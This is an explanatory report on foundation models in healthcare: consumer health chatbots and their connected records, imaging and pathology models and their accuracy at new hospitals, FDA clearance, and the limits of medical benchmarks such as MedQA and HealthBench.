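# Foundation models in healthcare: the gap between research results and safe use by patients

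## What foundation models are and where patients meet them

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which takes in and produces text, and often images too. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all run on LLMs. In healthcare, the same model can explain a blood test to a patient, draft a doctor's letter and help dispute an insurer's decision, although nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks.

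Most older medical AI tools did one job each. For example, a developer collects many thousands of photographs of the retina, pays specialists to mark the ones that show diabetic eye disease, and trains a model to reproduce their marks. The finished tool checks a photograph for that disease only. This makes it fairly easy to test, because testers can run it on a new set of marked photographs and count how many cases it catches. *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a review by the US non-profit Digital Medicine Society, puts the sensitivity of autonomous screening tools above 90% for conditions such as diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma, meaning that they flag more than 90% of the people who have the disease.

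Unlike the retinal tool, an LLM has no fixed question to answer. People ask it about a rash, a bill or a parent's new tablets in their own words, and it returns free text that may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. No single number measures its accuracy the way sensitivity measures the retinal tool's. Developers have also trained foundation models on scans and health records, but the ones the public talks to are LLMs.

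### How a general model becomes a health product

An LLM first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, some of it medical. Companies then adapt it for healthcare in four main ways, usually combining several.

Further training changes the model itself. People rate its answers or write better ones, and the training pushes the model towards answers that score well. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes two years of work with more than 260 physicians, who commented on model outputs over 600,000 times across 30 areas of focus. Physicians also write the rubrics (lists of criteria, each worth points) that OpenAI uses to grade the answers.

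A company can give a model instructions without changing the model itself, by placing the same text before every conversation. The company might, for instance, instruct the model to ask about pregnancy before discussing a drug. Users can often add their own instructions. The first version of ChatGPT Health let them name sensitive subjects for the model to avoid.

In retrieval, software searches for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's product favours information from credible health organisations in 50 countries and shows answer cards written by Harvard Health. The answers include citations so that readers can check them, though readers may not do so.

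Connected records work like retrieval, except that the documents are the patient's own. HealthEx, a startup, gathers a person's records from many hospitals and connects them to Anthropic's Claude. Claude fetches only the portion of the record it needs, according to HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *HealthEx* listing shows separate tools for medications, lab results, vital signs, allergies, immunisations and conditions. If a user asks whether a cholesterol reading has gone up, the model calls the lab-results tool and uses the figures it receives to write its answer. If it never calls the allergies tool, allergies in the record cannot affect that answer. The record may also be out of date. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns that a medication can stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking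 it.

Only further training changes what the model has learned. Because the other methods change the information available to it when it answers, two people using the same model can get quite different advice, depending on what they connected and what the software fetched.

### A sore calf, and the vocabulary of urgency

A 52-year-old woman comes home from a nine-hour flight. Two days later, on a Saturday evening, her left calf is swollen, warm and sore.

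A pulled muscle, a skin infection, a burst cyst behind the knee or a blood clot in a deep vein could each explain this. That list of possible causes is called the differential diagnosis. The clot matters most, since part of it can break off, travel to the lungs and kill her. Triage means deciding how urgently she needs care, which doesn't require knowing the cause. The disposition is the resulting course of action, anywhere from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

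A sensible disposition here is a same-day assessment, probably with an ultrasound scan. Advice to rest the leg and see a doctor in a week would be under-triage, meaning less urgent care than the case needs. Sending an ambulance would be over-triage, meaning more urgent care than it needs, unless she has chest pain or is short of breath. Under-triage is the more frightening mistake, but over-triage also burdens her and whoever is waiting behind her in the emergency department.

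Researchers often test models with vignettes, which are short written patient cases. A four-line vignette about this woman would give the model the facts that matter, including her age, the flight and the state of her leg. The woman herself might type that her leg hurts and ask if she overdid it at the gym, without mentioning the flight.

### How much the model does on its own

Products differ in what stands between the model's output and the patient, and four degrees of independence cover most of them.

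In the most cautious use, the model drafts for a clinician, who decides what reaches the patient. Ambient documentation tools, for example, listen to a visit and write the note. The Digital Medicine Society found that they cut documentation time by 31 to 47% in pilots but can put factual errors into the record. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes Margie Albers, a family physician in rural Montana, who uses one of these tools for notes and OpenEvidence to check guidelines.

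Foundation models in healthcare are already starting to carry out tasks as well as draft text. In November 2026, OpenAI added computer-use agents, models that operate other software by themselves, to its product for health institutions (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). Clinicians who used to check a paragraph may now have to check a series of steps. The Digital Medicine Society warns that an error in an early step can lead to a result that looks coherent but is clinically wrong.

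Foundation models can also interview patients before a visit. The model asks about the complaint, follows up on the replies and gives the clinician a summary, which may include a differential diagnosis. The patient deals with the model directly, but a clinician still sees the patient before deciding on treatment. The main weakness is that the model may not ask an important question, and the clinician can't tell from a fluent summary what is missing.

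Some products also give health advice directly to the public. These products are patient-facing, meaning that the person reads output no clinician has checked. Only the user can check the answer, and they asked because they did not know it. This group includes consumer health chatbots, which are patient-facing LLM products offered outside any health service, and ordinary ChatGPT when someone types in a symptom.

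At the far end, the system's diagnosis, prescription or referral takes effect without a clinician's involvement. Autonomous retinal screening does this for a narrow question. Among the big consumer assistants, Amazon's Health AI comes closest to this. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that Amazon built it to take actions for users, including connecting them to providers and managing their medications. Booking an appointment is a much smaller step than prescribing, but an assistant that offers the woman with the sore calf a routine slot on Thursday has in effect triaged her.

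Some services are hard to classify. Ping An Good Doctor (2026), a Chinese company, describes its AI doctor as "AI responses in seconds + full-process supervision by human doctors", which doesn't specify when doctors check the replies or whether they check all of them. The model is drafting if a doctor reads each reply before the patient does, but it is advising the public if doctors check replies only afterwards or check only a sample.

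### The consumer products in late 2026

OpenAI's product has changed most over the year. ChatGPT Health, announced on 7 January 2026, was a separate space inside ChatGPT, open to a small group of early users and a waitlist. Data that users connected there was not available in their other chats, and OpenAI presented this separation as a protection. On 23 July it launched Health in ChatGPT for US adults on free and paid plans. ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation, for example to allow for an allergy when someone asks for a restaurant. The change is a reasonable response to how people behaved, since more than 70% of health conversations among people with access to the early version had taken place outside the separate space. But it also means that the company dropped one of its advertised safeguards within about six months.

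The July version connects to Apple Health, One Medical (Amazon's primary care chain), the lab-testing company Function Health and records from US hospital systems. Those hospital systems include hospitals that use Epic and Oracle Health record systems, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. A user can ask it to compare a new result with old ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment or prepare questions for the next.

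ChatGPT can also send unprompted updates when new records sync or when a trend appears in the Apple Health data, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. It cannot edit a hospital's records or write to Apple Health. It can change only its own profile of the user's conditions, medications and family history.

At launch, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected data. Since September 2026, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". The menu lists that option after "Allow read actions", which suggests that it also allows reading, so a new user who keeps the default probably sees no prompt before ChatGPT reads a lab result.

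OpenAI's rivals offer similar features that differ in the details. In January, Anthropic announced links to HealthEx, Function Health, Apple Health and Android Health Connect (Fortune, 2026). The Apple link was for US subscribers on the paid Pro and Max plans, according to MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health in the US* (2026). Microsoft opened a waitlist for Copilot Health in March. Copilot Health reads data from more than 50 wearable devices and, through HealthEx, from over 50,000 US hospitals and other providers. According to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, the product is now in preview for adult Microsoft 365 subscribers in the US. Microsoft keeps health chats separate from the rest of Copilot, a separation OpenAI gave up, and does not store the connected records.

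Google's Health Coach, built with the Gemini models, left preview in May 2026 at $9.99 a month, first for owners of Fitbit and Pixel watches. Google advertises it mostly for help with sleep, workouts and meals, but US users can also sync their medical records and ask about them.

Amazon gave Health AI to One Medical members in January. By March it was putting the assistant on its main website, with human providers available by virtual visit (Fierce Healthcare, *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website, expands free virtual care*). TNW (2026) reported that Amazon planned to reach all US customers within weeks, and that it stands apart because it owns the clinics and the pharmacy that the assistant can send people to.

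OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all say their tools are not for diagnosis, although Microsoft's example questions include what a user's symptoms might mean.

In China the largest product is Afu, from the financial technology company Ant Group. It added live video in November 2026. When a Yicai Global reporter tried this with a skin complaint, Afu asked for more details while viewing the skin, then made suggestions (*Ant's AI Health Management App to Offer Medical Suggestions via Videos*, 2026). A human doctor can also join the call, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*阿福用户已达1.5亿！蚂蚁CEO韩歆毅：AI更大价值是让人少生病、少生大病*, 2026). An international version of Afu went live in Africa in early December.

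### How many people ask, and why

By OpenAI's own count, more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness in January 2026, and more than 300 million by July. The category is broad enough to include both someone planning a workout and someone with chest pain.

The figure that has caused more confusion is from *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, also published in January, which reported that more than 40 million people a day turned to ChatGPT with healthcare questions. Axios broke the story in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, then corrected it because the figure was worldwide, not just American. These people were using ordinary ChatGPT, not ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced that same month and was letting only a few people try. A second 40 million figure, which counts messages rather than people, appeared in the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings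 free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) gave OpenAI's estimate that Americans sent over 40 million messages a week in October about somebody else's healthcare.

The daily and weekly figures for January suggest that the average person who asked about health in a given week did so on one or two days. This estimate is rough, because the two counts may define health differently. But the pattern looks more like people asking when they have a problem than like a daily habit.

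Other companies' figures can't be added to OpenAI's weekly total because they measure different things. Microsoft says its consumer products answer more than 50 million health questions a day. Afu has 150 million users in China and answers about 20 million questions a day, as the technology news site 钛媒体 reported in *阿福App国际版已在非洲地区上线*. The 150 million is cumulative and includes people who tried it once and left. Ping An's figure of 90 million counts monthly users of the insurance, banking and other apps that carry its AI doctor, whether or not they consult it.

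OpenAI reported that three in five US adults had used AI for their health in the previous three months, but Axios described the survey as one of ChatGPT users. If that is right, the share among all US adults is presumably lower.

Companies most often say that people ask chatbots about their health because access to care is poor. Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, told reporters in July that the average US appointment lasts under 15 minutes and leaves people to sort through scattered information alone. Microsoft cites long waits and too few clinicians. Doctors have made the argument too. A commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarised in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), attributes the reliance on chatbots more to failed access to care than to a liking for the technology.

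OpenAI's usage data show that people ask ChatGPT about health when clinics are closed, but they don't show that the closures are the reason. OpenAI found that seven in ten US health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defined as 8am to 5pm. But those hours make up only 38% of the week if weekends are included and 27% if they are not, so if people used ChatGPT evenly around the clock, 62 to 73% of conversations would fall outside them. Allowing for sleep would lower that range, so OpenAI's figure would stand out a little more.

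The pattern is similar for distance from a hospital. The company counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from US "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Its state-by-state counts for a sample month add up to only about 555,000, so one of the two periods is probably mislabelled. Either figure is a small part of the traffic. Wyoming has the highest share, at 4.15%, which seems to mean that even there about 96% of health messages came from within half an hour of a hospital.

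Chinese figures fit somewhat better with the idea that people use these tools because care is hard to reach. 凤凰网's *阿福冲上1.5亿用户，健康AI的“国民级”之路是怎么走出来的？* (2026) reports that 55% of Afu's users live in third-tier or smaller cities, a quarter are elderly, and 16% of consultations come in the early hours.

People often use chatbots for reasons that have little to do with finding a doctor. Americans send ChatGPT between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance. Others want a lab result explained in plain words, or help looking after a relative. OpenAI published the story of Ayrin Santoso in San Francisco, whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed tiredness, but ChatGPT warned of a hypertensive crisis and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure and went to hospital. This is a good example of correct triage by a chatbot, but OpenAI selected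 it and would be unlikely to publish an example of incorrect triage.

### Use ahead of evidence

OpenAI supported the July launch with scores on tests that grade the model's answers against physician-written rubrics, and with extensive trials of the product by physicians before release. Both assess the quality of the answers, but they don't show what users did next, including whether they reached the right care sooner or stayed in bed when they should have gone to hospital. By then, the weekly audience had already passed 300 million.

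Adoption is slower inside health services. The Digital Medicine Society estimates that roughly 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use, and that only 15 to 25% of clinical departments move from evaluation to routine use. Those figures cover all clinical AI, so they are only a rough guide to LLMs. Pilots usually fail because the tool disrupts the way people work, it requires manual data entry, the hospital's records sit in systems that cannot exchange data, or clinicians do not trust output they cannot verify. There are exceptions, such as a Stanford Health Care tool for querying patient records, which has spread to thousands of clinicians and patients.

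Healthcare institutions have been slower to adopt AI than the people who work in them. Two-thirds of US physicians told the American Medical Association that they used AI for at least one purpose in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, though only 12% used it to help with diagnosis. Many clinicians, like their patients, use consumer tools that the clinicians' employers have not vetted.

The gap is therefore between unsupervised and supervised use. Hundreds of millions of people a week get health advice from these models that no clinician checks. This use most needs strong evidence, but the evidence behind it comes from grading the models' answers. Supervised use, where someone has a chance to catch mistakes, often doesn't get past the pilot stage.

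## Models trained on scans, records and body signals

Some foundation models take in a brain scan, a slide of tumour tissue, a patient's record or a heart tracing, and produce a score, an alert or a draft report rather than hold a conversation. Like the older retinal tool, they are usually used for a narrow task, but unlike it, they learn mostly from data that no specialist has labelled.

### Learning from unlabelled data

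Hospitals hold millions of old scans, and paying radiologists to mark them all would cost far too much. Self-supervised learning trains a model on unmarked scans. Software hides part of a scan, the model predicts what is missing, and the software compares the prediction with the hidden part. To do this well on brain scans, the model has to learn what a normal brain looks like and how, for example, a large tumour pushes aside the tissue around it.

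*Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 67 studies of such models. Self-supervised learning was the main training method in 48 of them, and its most common form was hiding parts of the image. Some developers instead use contrastive learning, in which the model learns to match two altered copies of one scan and to tell them apart from other scans.

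*Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroVFM, a brain-imaging model from the University of Michigan that learns through a refined version of the hiding exercise. The software divides each three-dimensional scan into small blocks and gives the model roughly a quarter of them for MRI, or a fifth for CT. The model turns these visible blocks into lists of numbers that summarise them, then predicts the lists for the hidden blocks. A second copy of the model, which receives the whole scan, produces the target lists. After each attempt, the software adjusts the first copy to bring its predictions closer to the targets, and makes the second copy slightly more like the first. Because the model predicts summaries, it doesn't have to reproduce random noise in the picture. The team also trained a version that rebuilt the picture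 itself, but it did slightly worse on diagnostic tests.

The same idea works for other kinds of data. A digitised pathology slide is too large to process at once, so developers cut it into thousands of tiles and train the model on those. They can also put the diagnoses, prescriptions and test results from a patient's health record in time order and train a model to predict the next entry, much as an LLM predicts the next piece of text. For heart tracings, they can blank out a few seconds and train the model to fill in the missing beats.

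### Adapting the model to one task

At this stage the model can summarise a scan but can't name a disease. Developers then run scans with known diagnoses through the model and train a small classifier to turn the summaries into a score for each condition. They can leave the large model unchanged or adjust it too, which is called fine-tuning. In the radiology review, 45 of 67 studies used fine-tuning. In 17, researchers tested how well models performed with only a few labelled examples, commonly one to five per task.

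Kondepudi and colleagues left NeuroVFM unchanged and trained classifiers on top of it for 156 diagnoses. An LLM extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports on more than 444,000 past studies, and experts checked a sample. To match the performance of the models they compared it with, NeuroVFM needed 32 to 56% fewer positive examples for CT and 7 to 38% fewer for MRI. This should help most with rare diseases, where even a large hospital may have only a few dozen cases.

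### Results at home and elsewhere

Researchers usually report AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect model 100%.

NeuroVFM was trained on 5.24 million CT and MRI volumes that Michigan's health system collected over two decades of routine care. On patients scanned there in the following year, it averaged about 93% for both CT and MRI. Roughly a third of those patients also had older scans in the training data, but leaving them out changed the results little.

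For a test outside Michigan, the team trained a NeuroVFM-based Alzheimer's classifier on one public research collection and applied it, without further training, to two others. It scored 93.5% on one and 88.1% on the other. HLIP, a model trained on the same Michigan scans paired with radiologists' reports, scored 76.2% and 69.1%. NeuroVFM's results are good, but the task was to separate people with normal cognition from people with established dementia, which is easier than judging the borderline cases that a memory clinic sees. HLIP did better than NeuroVFM on most tasks in a small public collection of head CTs.

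NeuroVFM's hardest test took place in the health system where it was developed. For one week in January 2026, the model, paired with an LLM, wrote reports on the head and neck scans of 1,155 patients there, without affecting their care. Clinicians then judged from the reports alone which cases were urgent. The reports missed the critical finding in 21 of the 155 patients who had one, or about one in seven, even though the model averages 93% on a benchmark.

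GPT-5, a general model released in 2025, missed nearly four times as many. It worked from a reduced set of flat images, and OpenAI has since replaced it, so newer chatbots may do better. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about uploading scans to consumer chatbots.

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* describes a version of the Prov-GigaPath model that uses slides of lung tumours to predict whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, information that helps doctors choose a drug. Its average AUC across several outside groups of patients was 86.1%. An older type of model had reached 82.6% in an earlier study, though on different patients.

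### Why accuracy falls in a new hospital

Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, warn that the accuracy of these models often drops significantly on external data. One cause is that scanners from different makers produce different contrast and noise, hospitals choose different slice thicknesses, and pathology laboratories stain and digitise their slides differently. Patients also differ between hospitals, so a model trained at a specialist centre has learned from patients with more advanced disease than a community hospital usually treats.

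Recording habits matter most for models trained on health records. If doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they are worried about a patient, the model can learn to treat the order itself as a sign of danger. At a hospital where everyone gets the test on admission, the order doesn't indicate danger.

Kondepudi and colleagues tested one such change by training classifiers on CT scans and testing them on MRI scans, for nine diagnoses common to both. NeuroVFM lost less than 5 points of AUROC, while the models they compared it with mostly did worse. Switching from CT to MRI is a bigger change of equipment than switching between two hospitals' CT scanners. But the scans all came from one health system, and moving a model to another hospital changes the equipment, the patients and the recording habits at once.

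AUROC can also stay the same when a model starts to miss more cases, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. If a new scanner lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but fewer sick patients will cross the fixed threshold that triggers an alert.

Many developers don't test whether their models work across different hospitals or scanners. Of the 67 radiology studies that Vergara-Richart and colleagues reviewed, 23 explicitly tested a model across hospitals and only 4 across scanners. In lung cancer pathology, *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* found that only about 10% of 239 papers described a test on outside data.

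*nnFoundation* (2026), which introduces a family of radiology models, used a stronger design. Outside partners, including Siemens Healthineers, tested the models without the developers' involvement. Each partner compared the pretrained model with an identical network trained from scratch, so any difference came from the pretraining. The results varied more between institutions and datasets than in the developers' own benchmark.

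### How many have clearance, and for what

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical AI products companies may sell. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 authorisations on the FDA's public list up to the end of 2025, including 331 from that year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 258 for 2025, perhaps because it used an earlier version of the list. By September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three-quarters of the authorisations up to the end of 2025 were in radiology, and AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts only nine in pathology.

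Most of these products are not foundation models. The list doesn't mark the ones that are, although the FDA has said it will explore ways to tag them. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), a survey by the consultancy Innolitics, identified 14 cleared foundation-model devices as of 1 May. But the FDA summaries for only two of the 14 use the phrase "foundation model". Innolitics inferred that eight others qualified from press releases, research papers or the range of conditions a product covers. One of those eight, Paige's prostate cancer tool, is doubtful because it received its authorisation in 2021 and, as Innolitics points out, runs on an older design than Virchow, the foundation model that Paige later trained on more than 1.5 million slides.

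The two that use the phrase both come from the Israeli company Aidoc. In its January summary for the first, the FDA (2026) notes that Aidoc's earlier tool for tears in the aorta also came from a foundation model. The FDA's documents therefore support a count of at least three, and the true number is probably higher.

The January tool checks CT scans of the trunk for 11 urgent problems, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture. A second tool, which the FDA (2026) cleared in February, checks for four more, including a collapsed lung and a large aortic aneurysm. Both are triage tools that flag suspicious scans so that radiologists read them sooner.

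Aidoc tested the January tool on 1,769 scans from six US sites. Depending on the condition, it caught 94 to 99% of cases and left 96 to 99% of scans without the condition unflagged. These results are strong, but the test had two weaknesses. The test scans differed from the training scans in "time or center", so some may have come from hospitals that also supplied training scans. And about half the scans in each test showed the condition, a far higher share than a hospital would see.

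The second weakness affects how a radiologist should read an alert. If 20 of every 1,000 scans showed appendicitis, the tool would correctly flag about 20 scans and wrongly flag another 22, so more than half its appendicitis alerts would be false. It also looks for 11 conditions at once, and adding up the false-alarm rates suggests that it could flag as many as a quarter of the scans with none of the conditions. The share would be lower if the mistakes fell on the same scans.

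Clearance requires less evidence than patients might assume. About 96% of the authorisations that Lee and Youn counted used a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Stanford HAI reports that only 2.4% of devices with clinical studies had data from randomised trials.

Clearance is also weak evidence of use. Lee and Youn write that "authorization is not adoption", and the FDA's list doesn't record how many hospitals have bought a tool or how often anyone uses it. The Digital Medicine Society's low estimate of routine use across clinical AI suggests that many cleared tools are rarely used. According to Stanford HAI, the tools gaining users are those that fit into work clinicians already do, such as note-taking software and systems that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

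### Why patients rarely use these tools directly

The simplest reason patients can't use imaging models on their own is that they can't scan themselves. If a woman with a sore calf needs to know on a Saturday evening whether to go to hospital, an imaging model can't help until someone there has ordered a scan. The model's output also needs interpreting, since a flag for a blocked bowel means little without an examination and the patient's history.

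The terms of clearance are another barrier. The FDA cleared Aidoc's January tool for prescription use by hospitals and trained specialists. Its preview images are marked with a warning that they are not for diagnosis, and a clinician who receives an alert must look at the full scan. How well clinicians check these scans is a separate problem.

The FDA clears a product for a stated purpose, so clearing one Aidoc tool does not clear its underlying model for any other use. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on letting developers file confidential information about a foundation model for its reviewers to consult. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each product's maker would still have to show that it is safe and effective. Broader models are therefore still waiting for clearance. Harrison.Rad 1.5, which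 was trained on about 6 million imaging studies and drafts whole radiology reports, is open to researchers but is not cleared for clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai updates radiology foundation model*.

Body signals are the main exception, because people can record them at home. In September 2025 the FDA cleared an Apple feature that uses a light sensor to track blood flow and warns people of possible high blood pressure. According to Innolitics, Apple developed it with self-supervised learning on data from more than 86,000 people, and users need no prescription. Anyone who gets a warning can check it with an ordinary blood pressure cuff.

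### Connecting a tool and testing it locally

A cleared tool still has to fit into a hospital's computer systems. With Aidoc's tool, software first selects scans whose descriptive labels match a preset list, then removes details that identify the patient and uploads the images to the cloud. The model analyses them and sends any alert to the clinician's desktop, on average 45 seconds after the process starts. The clinician then opens the original scan in the hospital's image archive. If a hospital labels some of its scans unusually, the software may never send them to the model, and the absence of an alert will look the same as a clean result.

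Logs help to catch this kind of failure. Muneer and colleagues call for comprehensive logging, audit trails and a procedure for investigating incidents. In practice, a hospital would need to record which version of the model processed each scan, what it flagged and what the radiologist eventually found, because without the radiologist's finding the hospital can't count the cases the model missed.

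A hospital can test the tool locally as Michigan did, by running it silently on every patient while clinicians compare its output with the radiologists' reports. Michigan saw 155 critical cases in its week of testing, and the tool's true detection rate could still plausibly have been between 81 and 92%. A smaller hospital with a tenth as many cases would need about ten weeks to be equally sure. It would also have to repeat the test after buying a new scanner, because Aidoc's model is locked, meaning it does not keep learning and so cannot adjust to the change.

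## Benchmarks: how medical ability is scored before release

An LLM's free text is harder to score than an imaging tool's alerts, so developers judge it mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers can easily repeat a benchmark on every new model, and companies usually cite the results when they announce that a model has improved at medicine.

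### Examination questions

The standard medical benchmark used to be MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, scored by the percentage a model answers correctly. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports scores of 60.2% for GPT-3.5, 67.6% for Flan-PaLM and 86.1% for the base version of GPT-4, all achieved within a few months. Med-PaLM was the first model to pass, according to *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025). By 2024 Med-Gemini had reached 91.2%, as *Med42-v2* (2024) notes, and *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) puts the best results at about 99%.

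Leading models score so close to the maximum on MedQA that it can't show which of two is better. Other knowledge tests have the same problem. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* (2026) ran eight current models on eight shortlisted medical benchmarks to see which benchmarks could still distinguish between the models. It dropped three knowledge tests because the top three models all scored at least 85% on them.

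Exam questions also leave out much of a doctor's work. Like vignettes, they supply the relevant facts, but they also list the possible answers, so a question about the woman with the sore calf would include a blood clot among the choices. The answer format alone can change a model's triage score.

### Grading free text with rubrics

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test the kind of answer people get from a chatbot. It contains 5,000 conversations, some with lay people and some with clinicians, and 262 physicians worked on it. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model's task is "to provide the best possible response to the user's last message".

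In HealthBench, physicians write a separate rubric for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and covers one thing, such as a fact the answer should include, a question it should ask or a mistake it should avoid. GPT-4.1 then acts as the LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) and decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. An answer meets a negative criterion by making the mistake it describes.

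Software adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative points for mistakes, and divides the total by the sum of the positive points.

Suppose the woman writes that her calf has been swollen and warm since a long flight, and a physician has written three criteria for scoring the reply. One of them covers massage because massaging the calf could break off part of a clot.

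| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a medical assessment the same day | +10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about chest pain or shortness of breath | +5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Suggests massaging the calf | −8 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total, out of 15 | | 2 | 5 | −8 |
| Score | | 13% | 33% | −53% |

Answer B scores higher than answer A, although only A includes the advice to get her leg checked that day. A higher-scoring answer is therefore not always safer, especially when several minor strengths can outweigh one vital piece of advice.

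Physicians writing a benchmark's scoring criteria can deduct points for a dangerous omission as well as withholding the points for it. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. The answer earned 7 points for recommending fluids. It missed out on 8 for not giving a dose of clotting factor and 10 for not telling the clinician to call for help straight away. It also lost 10 points for never mentioning calling for help, which left it with −3 out of a possible 25, or −12%. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, instead gives no credit to an answer that covers too few of them.

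Published accounts of HealthBench differ on how to handle scores below zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives a formula in which a single answer can score below zero and only the average over all conversations is limited to between 0 and 100%. *InclusionMed* treats OpenAI's later benchmark the same way. Ravichandran and colleagues' code instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging. Averaging answer C with a perfect answer gives 23% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

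Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for Synduct, report that the company's medical assistant, DR. INFO, scored 68% on the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations, compared with OpenAI's published 46% for GPT-5. If they used the rule in their code, more generous scoring could explain some of that lead. Researchers also use different models as judges, such as GPT-4 in place of GPT-4.1, so HealthBench scores from different papers may not be comparable.

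### Scores in late 2026

HealthBench no longer separates current models well either. When the InclusionMed Collaboration ran its eight models on it, from small, cheap ones to the flagships, the scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points, so the project dropped HealthBench too. On the tasks for health professionals that the project kept, the same models' average scores ranged from 24.1 to 55.6 out of 100.

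OpenAI's newer test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which a clinician asks a model for help. It also uses rubrics, but adjusts the score for answer length, which can sway automated graders. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the cases come from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's everyday answers are bad.

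At launch OpenAI reported 59.0 for GPT-5.4 running inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

Scores have risen since. *InclusionMed* breaks down its November results by type of work, and the lowest of GPT-6 Astra's five scores was 61.4. The model's overall score must therefore be at least 61.4, well above what GPT-5.4 scored on its own in OpenAI's tests earlier in the year.

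The category scores are more useful than the total. Across the project's ten highest-ranked models, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients (based on few cases), 55.5 for clinical decisions, and 48.8 for safety and ethics. Individual models' safety and ethics scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. All ten models also did worse at planning treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. When the project sorted the rubric criteria by what they tested, the models did worst at gathering and clarifying information, earning a median of 66.1% of the points. Patients usually won't notice that a model has skipped an important question, though a clinician may.

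### OpenAI's comparison with physicians

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes a more direct comparison. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing the physicians' replies with those of several models. The panel assessed accuracy, completeness, communication, instruction following and how much each reply would help with a health decision.

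The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which was available to free ChatGPT users, above the physicians. It also found that the model was less likely than the physicians to miss warning signs, fail to ask for context or ignore what care was available locally.

The physicians weren't rushed, could look things up, and didn't grade their own work, which rules out some easy explanations for why physicians preferred the model's replies. Their preference is real evidence that the model writes good replies.

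But the task suited ChatGPT, which routinely writes complete replies to strangers. Few doctors spend their days doing this. They normally ask questions, examine the patient and see how things develop. OpenAI also designed the comparison, chose the conversations and set the criteria. It uses a network of physicians both to shape the model's answers and to evaluate them, so the model has had a lot of practice at writing answers that physician reviewers like, presumably much more than the doctors who wrote the replies.

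OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew which replies came from a model. Even if nobody told them, they may have been able to tell from the style. The 3,500 figure is the number of responses reviewed, so the number of different conversations was probably much smaller. No patient acted on the replies. The result supports the claim that GPT-5.5 Instant writes better single replies than physicians do under these conditions, but not that a patient is better off asking ChatGPT than seeing a doctor.

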